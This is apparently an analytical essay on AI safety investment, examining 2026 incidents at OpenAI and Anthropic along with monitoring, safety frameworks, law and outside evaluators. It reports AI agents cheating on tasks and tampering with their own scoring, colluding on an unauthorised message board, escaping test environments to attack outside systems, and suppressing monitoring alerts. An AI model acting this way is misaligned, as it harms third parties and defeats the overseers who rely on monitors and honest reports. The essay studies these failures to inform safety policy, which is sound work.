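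People also failed to pass on what they knew. One OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see its significance. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, as quoted by Axios, uses "could have" instead of "should have".

The test was another weak point. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Hard tasks might have caused trouble even if all of them had been solvable. Checking that test tasks can be solved is tedious and gets little outside attention.

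The three incidents at Anthropic began when a mistake in a test system run by an outside company left internet access open. Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of that system. It generally reviewed only a sample of records from such tests, and only afterwards. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, pointed out in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months.

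A fault in a different safeguard lasted longer. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers, programs that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractor chats until April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's own report, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low".

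In several of these cases, the company had a safeguard that might have helped but had not applied it everywhere. Suppose, for example, that a monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions where it runs, but runs on only 80% of a company's AI activity. If all the activity is equally dangerous, the monitor catches 76% of dangerous actions overall. Improving its catch rate to 99% would raise that to about 79%, while running it everywhere would raise it to 95%. Yet a high catch rate is good publicity in a product announcement, and few outsiders ask how much of the activity is monitored.

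### Alignment failed as well

The problem depended on the models' own tendencies as well as on configuration and monitoring. OpenAI lists four kinds of misbehaviour that contributed: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Anthropic identifies a tendency to explain away evidence that a situation is real, and a readiness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

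More testing before release might not have revealed this. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests aimed at the behaviour. Risk assessments before deployment were among the experts' favourite measures. The audits' failure is a reason not to rely on such assessments alone, but it doesn't show that they are useless, since better tests might have caught the problem.

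Some of the work that makes models behave well is nearly invisible from outside. Anthropic trains its models partly in simulated tasks that reward success. If a task contains a loophole, the model learns that cheating is rewarded. By early 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than its staff could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month while it rebuilt its review process, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as loopholes and broken instructions.

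Anthropic then tested directly whether this kind of quality control matters. It trained a large model on 80 real tasks that had loopholes, then ran it in simulations resembling the summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

This is better causal evidence than anything in the surveys because it includes a comparison of the same model before and after. It is still a company's test of its own work, under simulated conditions, with a high concentration of bad tasks. The test shows that neglecting the review could do serious damage, but it does not measure how much risk an extra month of review removes from an ordinary training run. Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks, so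 adding reviewers would not have been enough unless their decisions also improved.

### Did visible work displace the work that failed?

The failures were mostly in less visible work, as critics of visible spending would predict, but the companies' accounts don't show that visible work caused them. Before the incident, OpenAI was using its monitors on training runs and internal coding, which outsiders can't see either. Anthropic spent the spring limiting access to model weights and customer data, blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters and retiring old infrastructure. Neither company reports moving staff from test security to write a published framework or join a celebrated research team.

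Another explanation, that companies look after what they own, fits at least as well. Anthropic's spring effort mainly protected its own property and customers, while its tests put other people's systems at risk. There are also simpler explanations. The companies may have thought their test systems were secure enough, and OpenAI had in fact tested the one that failed. Some safeguards were left out on purpose, because testing how dangerous a model can be requires a model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI has found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software around its commercial products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems, but a test that included them might also underestimate what the model could do.

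Visible safety work helped the less visible kind in one respect. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and says the disclosure prompted the review. The Office of Rep. Casar found nothing in Anthropic's response to suggest that the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. If that is right, OpenAI's disclosure did more to get the records reviewed than any of Anthropic's internal procedures. Incident reporting was also the measure on which the survey's experts agreed most.

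### The trouble with hindsight

Accidents draw attention to the safety measures that were missing, which in these incidents were test configuration and monitoring. Measures that worked leave less evidence, because no comparable list exists of the attacks that a careful audit or a delayed release prevented. These incidents therefore don't establish that test configuration and monitoring were the best uses of money.

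Accidents also have several causes, and removing any one of them may be enough to prevent the harm. Better monitoring might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and so might solvable test questions, a better-behaved model or a quick warning from the team that noticed something in May. Each precaution looks decisive on its own, but their benefits can't be added together, because once one had stopped the attack, the others would have had nothing left to prevent.

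OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning also relies on monitoring that the company improved after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. A monitor built in June, without that knowledge, might have missed the early signs or buried them among false alarms. It is encouraging that monitors work well on the incident they were tuned to detect, but this is weak evidence of how well they would detect the next one.

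The cases are also alike in that nearly all involved cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic considers such tests unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence and creativity and are run many thousands of times. We can learn little from the cases about the value of preventing weight theft or of research on models that deceive their developers. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which may prefer to blame a faulty setting they can fix within weeks rather than a flaw in the model that they can't. But both companies also admitted flaws in their models, which makes their accounts more believable.

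### Staff and delay before and after the incidents

Anthropic's best-known step was to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to the company's own post, this was part of a campaign that started in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as part of the company's response to the summer's incidents. The earliest incident also took place in April, but nobody at Anthropic knew about it until July, so it can't have prompted the move.

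If the engineers stayed for two to three months, they contributed roughly 25 to 38 person-years of work, more than OpenAI's Superalignment team of about 25 could have done in its single year. Anthropic also moved some researchers out of model training and paused most new product features. Anthropic says it made these changes because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, it was using many more AI agents internally, and its infrastructure was growing quickly. A developer can therefore expand less visible work before any public failure, at least when its own property is at stake.

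The work that the spring campaign missed began only after a failure. After July, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also halted some higher-risk training for several weeks, built classifiers that stop a model when it tries to leave a test system, and asked its outside testers to check their configurations before every test. OpenAI paused part of its training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. When it published its findings in late August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

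These changes are consistent with a safety budget that can grow, since much of the staff time came from product work and much of the delay affected research on making models more capable. OpenAI writes that the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". The increase may not be permanent, however. Most of the engineers on Anthropic's campaign returned to their previous work, and neither company published its total safety spending before and after. Anthropic's campaign also took priority over research where necessary, which could have included safety research. Reliability and privacy work benefits customers whether or not it prevents a disaster.

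The case for visible spending depends on safety budgets growing because observers praise a framework or a famous team. OpenAI's budget grew while the company was responding to a serious accident and to the abilities of its next model, Astra, so that growth doesn't show that praise would have the same effect.

### Safety effort as a thermostat

If companies increase safety work after a visible failure, preventing such failures might lead them to do less of it. In 2026 some people concerned about AI risk extended this idea, arguing that safety effort works like a thermostat. On this view, warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of danger, which leads to more safety effort. That effort reduces the warning signs, and eventually effort falls too. It settles at a level that seems adequate for the problems people can see, which may be far below what the real danger requires.

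The argument also concerns commercial incentives. Companies will pay for some safety work anyway, because they gain from preventing accidents that would cause lawsuits, regulation or damage to their brands. If a charity funds the same work, a company can spend its own money on something else, perhaps on more capable models. On this view, outside funding would do more good if it went to work that companies would not pay for and that does not remove warning signs, such as political advocacy, methods of verifying a treaty, or research on controlling much more advanced AI.

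A simple invented model shows how strong the effect would have to be. Let *D* be the danger that would show itself without any safety work, *x* the safety work that outsiders contribute, and *E* the company's own effort. The warning signs that remain are *W* = *D* − *x* − *E*, and the company responds to them by setting *E* = *kW*. Total safety effort is then

*E* + *x* = (*kD* + *x*) / (1 + *k*)

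With *D* = 100 and *k* = 4, a company working alone contributes 80 units and leaves 20 units of warning signs. If outsiders add 10 units, the company cuts its effort to 72 and the total rises only to 82. The company's cut offsets four fifths of the outsiders' work, and it would offset all of it only if the company reacted to warning signs with unlimited strength. Work on a danger that gives no warning signs would not enter this equation, so the company would have no reason to cut its effort in response.

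Some who accept the argument divide the future into three periods: one when AI systems could not take over even without special precautions, one when only precautions prevent a takeover, and one when the systems could take over regardless. They would like many warning signs to appear during the first period, with little loss of safety, so that governments act in time. One version of this view suggests that companies should not yet use AI control, because containing a misbehaving model could suppress those signs. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* raises a similar doubt about solving obvious problems, but the harm it describes comes from earlier deployment rather than from reduced effort later.

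### Taking more risk instead of doing less safety work

A company can also use outside safety work as a reason to build or release something more dangerous. *Notes on risk compensation* separates this from crowding out. In the essay's model, a developer chooses how capable to make its AI after outsiders have done their safety work, and it maximises the probability that no catastrophe occurs multiplied by the value it gets if none does.

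In one version that fits these assumptions, the probability of survival is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), where *C* is capability and *S* is safety work. Survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without advanced AI is than a catastrophe. The developer's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, it chooses a capability of 1 and has a 61% chance of survival. If outsiders double the safety work to 4, it chooses a capability of 3 and its chance of survival falls to 47%. The developer prefers this result because it values the extra capability more than the lost safety, but everyone else faces a greater risk.

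The result depends on capability having no upper limit. If the developer could not raise capability beyond 3, doubling safety work again to 8 would raise the chance of survival to 69%. The essay uses aviation as an example. If aircraft were still as dangerous as the first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying had become common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from a pilot who flies recklessly. Racing drivers, by contrast, gain a lot from a little more speed, and the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in NASCAR.

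Developers may offset safety work by taking more risks, but it is unclear whether this effect is large in AI. Frontier developers probably take more risks in response, as racing drivers do, when a slightly better model wins many customers, and behave more like airlines when customers mainly want reliability. Developers also can't offset outsiders' safety work that comes after they have fixed their plans, so the timing of the work matters as well as the kind.

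### Objections to waiting for warning signs

The thermostat argument assumes that people draw the right lesson from an accident. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that most potential warning shots would instead cause confusion, because the link between the harm and AI would not be immediately clear. People might even worry less about the next case because they had heard of something similar before.

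The Hugging Face attack had a clearer effect, at least on the companies. But the accident was unusually informative, because OpenAI could trace the agents' actions in detail, publish an account and name the missing safeguards. Outsiders would have learned much less from an accident that left no records or that a company kept secret.

Anthropic's spring campaign counts against the strict version of the argument, because the company increased its effort when it expected danger, before it knew of any accident. The return of its engineers afterwards fits the thermostat comparison better. Some of the new effort may also be permanent. OpenAI's monitoring rule, for example, applies to future tests whether or not anything goes wrong, and it stays in place unless the company decides to drop it.

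There is a moral objection to withholding a precaution that would protect people in the hope that harm to them will persuade a government. A researcher who wants to alarm officials can demonstrate the danger in a controlled experiment, as Anthropic did with the model it deliberately trained badly. Small failures may also teach engineers how to prevent large ones, and a company can learn from a near miss.

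The argument is weakest when it treats all safety work as hiding problems. Monitoring and log review produce more warning signs if the company publishes what it finds, even though a better-behaved model produces fewer. For example, Anthropic's April incident served as a warning only after someone read the records in July.

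## What public commitments have achieved

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to read its own test records, so at least one public act led a rival to do safety work that was less visible. Public commitments may reduce risk in similar ways even when the money behind them would do more good elsewhere. They can reassure rivals, hold a developer to an expensive decision, let outsiders catch a broken promise, and spread to other companies and into law.

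### Reassuring rivals

Before the November 2024 US election, Brundage argued in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that companies and governments will cut corners on safety if they can't tell whether their rivals are being careful. A company that expects a reckless rival to overtake it has a reason to hurry, but less of one if it can see the rival taking precautions.

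Less visible work can't provide this reassurance, however good it is, because a rival reacts to what it believes a company is doing. In a hypothetical example, if a company's rival is careful, the company gets a payoff of 10 by being careful and 8 by hurrying. If the rival hurries, the company gets 2 by being careful and 5 by hurrying. The company will be careful only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to be careful. If the rival quietly doubles its log review, that estimate doesn't change. But an inspection that raises the estimate from 50% to 70% leads the company to be careful instead of hurrying, even if the rival was careful all along.

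Brundage wants such evidence to give outsiders high confidence that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or through weak security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete, and that outsiders would see signs of any harmful change of plan early enough to respond. He thought no testing before a release had come close to this standard. The evidence may also expose trade secrets or security details. He finds the most hope in arms control, where rival states have let inspectors into nuclear weapons facilities, and in chemical factories, where inspectors check for weapons production without revealing the owners' methods. He suggests neutral auditors who vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence, and rewards for whistleblowers who report, for example, that a company deceived its auditors about which model they were testing.

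*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) covers a harder version of the problem, in which the US government tries to convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. According to the paper, this is difficult if the rivals are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if they doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it against them. A modest increase in their confidence in US restraint might then be enough to prevent a war. These conclusions apply to companies only by analogy, but in the invented example, too, the company does not need certainty, because being 60% sure of its rival is enough.

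An expensive display may fail to reassure anyone. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one, because it can exploit its advantage later, so it will pay any upfront cost that a restrained state would. Suppose trust is worth 10 to a careful AI developer and 30 to a careless one, which would use it to avoid inspection. Both would pay 5 for a public display of concern, so observers would learn nothing from it. If the display cost 20, only the careless developer would pay for it. Spence's model avoids this problem because productive and unproductive workers gain the same wage from the signal, and the signal costs productive workers less.

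Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that fall only on those who break their word, such as assets in escrow that a state forfeits if it violates its commitment. A deposit of 40 would cost the careful developer nothing, and it would deter the careless one if inspectors caught more than 75% of breaches. Intentions can also change after a promise, because new people take over or because power changes the people who hold it. This is a reason to prefer arrangements that outlast the executives who announced them.

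Reassuring a company that its rivals are careful doesn't help if it would gain from hurrying anyway. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race, where each company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In his illustrative scenario, three racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, but a common rule on how much they devote to research would extend it to 69 months. Restraint by one company doesn't slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speeding up.

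Visibility may still be essential to a common rule, since companies will want to know whether the others are following it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal AI capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because a company that breaks an agreement on pace can build a larger lead before anyone can respond. In these models, compute disclosure would reduce risk by helping companies check whether others are following an agreement, and much less by setting an example.

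### Warnings that rivals don't believe

A developer that discovers a danger may want to warn the others, but the others have reason to suspect that it is exaggerating to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two companies that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because both fear losing their place in the race, they can get stuck with thresholds for action so high that even a compelling warning doesn't lead to joint action. A company that shares only its most alarming evidence can also damage trust in everything it shares.

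The discount can be large. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious danger, and that an honest company would warn of it in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. A warning should then raise the rival's estimate to 67%. If the rival thinks the company would issue a warning half the time even without evidence, the same warning raises its estimate to only 17%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. A company that has kept its tests and records private can't make its warnings that credible at short notice.

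Believing that the danger is real may not be enough to change companies' behavior either. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster changes little in a winner-takes-all race unless it changes what companies stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading governments to impose liability. It could even speed up the race. A company that thinks it has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and its rival only 80%, will consider it safer to win the race itself. The worse it expects a disaster to be, the stronger this incentive becomes. The Hugging Face attack was at least hard to dismiss as exaggeration, since it embarrassed the company that reported it and outsiders investigated it.

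### Thresholds that came before costly action

By publishing a threshold, a developer can commit itself to a decision before knowing how expensive it will be. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which its framework required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included both classifiers that block dangerous answers and tighter protection of the model weights. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that it had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out.

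The framework most likely led Anthropic to add the safeguards sooner. Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, since a company worried enough about biological weapons to write such a rule may also be worried enough to act without one. But no public accident had forced it to act, and without the rule it could easily have waited for firmer evidence that the model was dangerous. The framework also gave staff a reason to prepare the safeguards in advance, because a model that needed them could not go on sale until they were ready.

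In the same case, the threshold produced real safeguards, but the company could edit its own rule and the safeguards didn't cover everything. Earlier that month, Anthropic had revised its framework so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The classifiers also missed contractor chats for almost a year, and customers couldn't see the gap.

OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra is a larger and more ambiguous example. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards on a model with "Critical" capabilities even during development. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model for cyber risk. Axios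 reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI began a wider release two days later, with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

These steps followed the framework, but OpenAI had many other reasons to take them. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, and California had opened an investigation in August. Other leading companies were also restricting models with dangerous skills. OpenAI would probably have limited Astra's cyber abilities without a threshold, though perhaps later or with exceptions for important customers. But the threshold made an unrestricted release harder to defend, because OpenAI had said in advance what "Critical" would require.

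OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model is Critical, and it has a financial reason to find that a profitable model falls just short. It didn't do so here, which is some evidence that the framework works as intended. But a rating this high is also publicity, since it signals to customers and investors that the model is very powerful. A better test would be a model that is ready for sale when there has been no recent scandal and rivals already sell something equivalent. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 comes closer to this than OpenAI's.

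### Catching a broken promise

Critics caught xAI breaking its promise over Grok 4 because the promise was specific. But xAI broke it before California passed SB 53, when the main penalty was bad publicity.

A court may soon decide whether misleading safety claims can carry a heavier penalty than that. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He had served an investigative subpoena on the company in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and his office was monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law. In announcing the suit, he accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild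 West*, 2026).

The case depends partly on what OpenAI had told the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping from the test environment, while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and said it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

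California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to Bonk's *California Sues OpenAI After That Hugging Face Rogue Hacking Incident* (2026). Bonta counts 80 known incidents, so the penalty would be $200,000 if each were one violation, but far more if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement. He also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

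A penalty deters a breach only if its size, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the company gains. With a 50% chance of detection, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would deter only breaches worth less than $500,000. A short delay to a major model almost certainly costs a frontier developer more than that. Confiscating the profits isn't a full deterrent either, because a company that loses them half the time still gains on average. Court orders, lost customers and staff departures may therefore matter more than the fines.

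Penalties can also discourage honesty. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, as well as its research on how supervision gets harder as models improve. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer. But silence would not be a complete defence, because the state also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which concerns the company's actions as well as its promises, and Bonta also complains of OpenAI's lack of transparency. A law that required every developer to report the same incidents would reduce the disadvantage of being candid.

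### From company policy to law

In September 2025, about two years after Anthropic published the first safety framework, California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. The law's findings describe such frameworks as an existing industry practice. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

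Developers of the most capable models that sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, likewise commit to adopting a safety framework and giving the EU's AI Office access to it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the code is one way to meet duties under the AI Act that also apply to developers that don't sign. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, so breaches could cost a large developer far more than in California.

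The most important effect of the early frameworks may be their influence on law, because laws also reach developers that didn't want to write a framework. It is hard to know what lawmakers would have done without the companies' example. Europe was planning to regulate general-purpose AI before Anthropic published its framework. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. SB 53, which he later signed, mostly holds companies to commitments they write themselves, and Anthropic endorsed it. The frameworks may have made it possible to pass a law that would otherwise have failed, or they may have made a weaker law look sufficient.

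SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so a low-scoring framework can satisfy the law as long as the company follows it. Legislators can raise these minimum requirements later, and they already have specific texts to amend. Responsible Care improved in this way after critics showed what its first codes had failed to do, but this took over a decade.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

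Companies can copy a promise from each other much faster than legislation can require it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to match the commitment.

Anthropic acted first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text. Earlier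 that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A source said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

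According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic looks for evaluators with expertise, independence, access to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies. It also reports a comparison with accounting, where auditors have faced conflicts of interest. Unlike a bank, though, Anthropic chose its own examiner.

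By mid-October OpenAI had not presented a plan of its own. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations. The terms of these agreements differ considerably from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | Staff and time | What it studies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | Redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
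| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves which staff it can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
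| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as "scoped", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a similarly narrow task. Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's words. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look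 independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's continued control over people and information. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about the article's tone, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and sees value in their investigations, but says the evaluator programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* both report that OpenAI presented the programme as supporting the White House Accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention the stronger September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent check.

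The pledge therefore spread, but in a diluted form. "Embedded" could lose its meaning, as "extensively tested" does in Rosenstock's account of vague signals. The phrase "employee-level access" slowed the dilution because it was specific enough for critics to notice the shortfall within a day or two. So far, OpenAI has faced only criticism for the shortfall.

Even the diluted version is a large improvement on the earlier investigation. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Apollo's team will have about 500 working days. It can also publicly explain how OpenAI's restrictions limit its conclusions. It needs confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence before publishing something it learned from an employee, but it can say when OpenAI has refused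 to confirm a finding.

The main practical objection is that the teams are tiny. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and that most of their effort will go into keeping up with its documents. Random sampling can help find common faults. If 1% of test records showed a problem, 300 random records would include at least one example about 95% of the time. If the problem were in one record per 10,000, the chance would be only 3%. Evaluators will therefore need to search for rare failures deliberately or check whether the company's own monitors would find them, and METR plans to do both at OpenAI.

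If this kind of visible measure works, it should lead a company to do more of the less visible work, because the company will have a reason to read its logs before an evaluator does. By the end of November, however, OpenAI's evaluators had not yet reported, and nobody could say whether the programme had changed a decision about a model.

### What ties a signal to risk reduction

These cases suggest four features that make a public commitment more likely to reduce risk. Doing the promised work should be the easiest way to earn the credit. Outsiders should be able to check whether the developer has kept the commitment. It should cover results, such as incidents or successful attacks in tests, as well as inputs such as money and staff. A false report should harm the developer more than it helps. The table applies these features to three commitments, with entries based on judgement rather than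 measurement.

| Feature | OpenAI's 20% compute pledge | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber risk | Anthropic's access for METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work is the cheapest way to earn credit | No; the announcement was enough | Partly; OpenAI could avoid the duties by rating a model lower | Mostly; documents alone won't impress people who can read internal records |
| Outsiders can check it | No | Yes for the restricted release, only partly for the rating | METR can, and the public can read what it publishes |
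| It covers results | No, only compute | Partly; it covers what a model can do, but less fully whether the safeguards work | Yes, including incidents |
| Misreporting has a price | Little beyond bad publicity | A fine under SB 53, though a small one | METR can contradict the company in public, and SB 53 also applies |

The compute pledge does worst, although a few extra sentences would have improved it. OpenAI could have defined the total, set an amount for each year, and let the team's leaders publish what they received. These figures would still have measured only an input, but outsiders would have learned of the shortfall while the team still existed.

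The main weakness of the cyber threshold is that the company assigns the rating itself and loses money if the rating is high. An outside evaluator with access to the model before release could check the rating, so the threshold and the evaluator would be more useful together than either is alone. The arrangement with METR comes closest to having all four features, but Anthropic entered it voluntarily. It would be a stronger commitment if Anthropic would lose something by ending it or by replacing METR after an unwelcome report.
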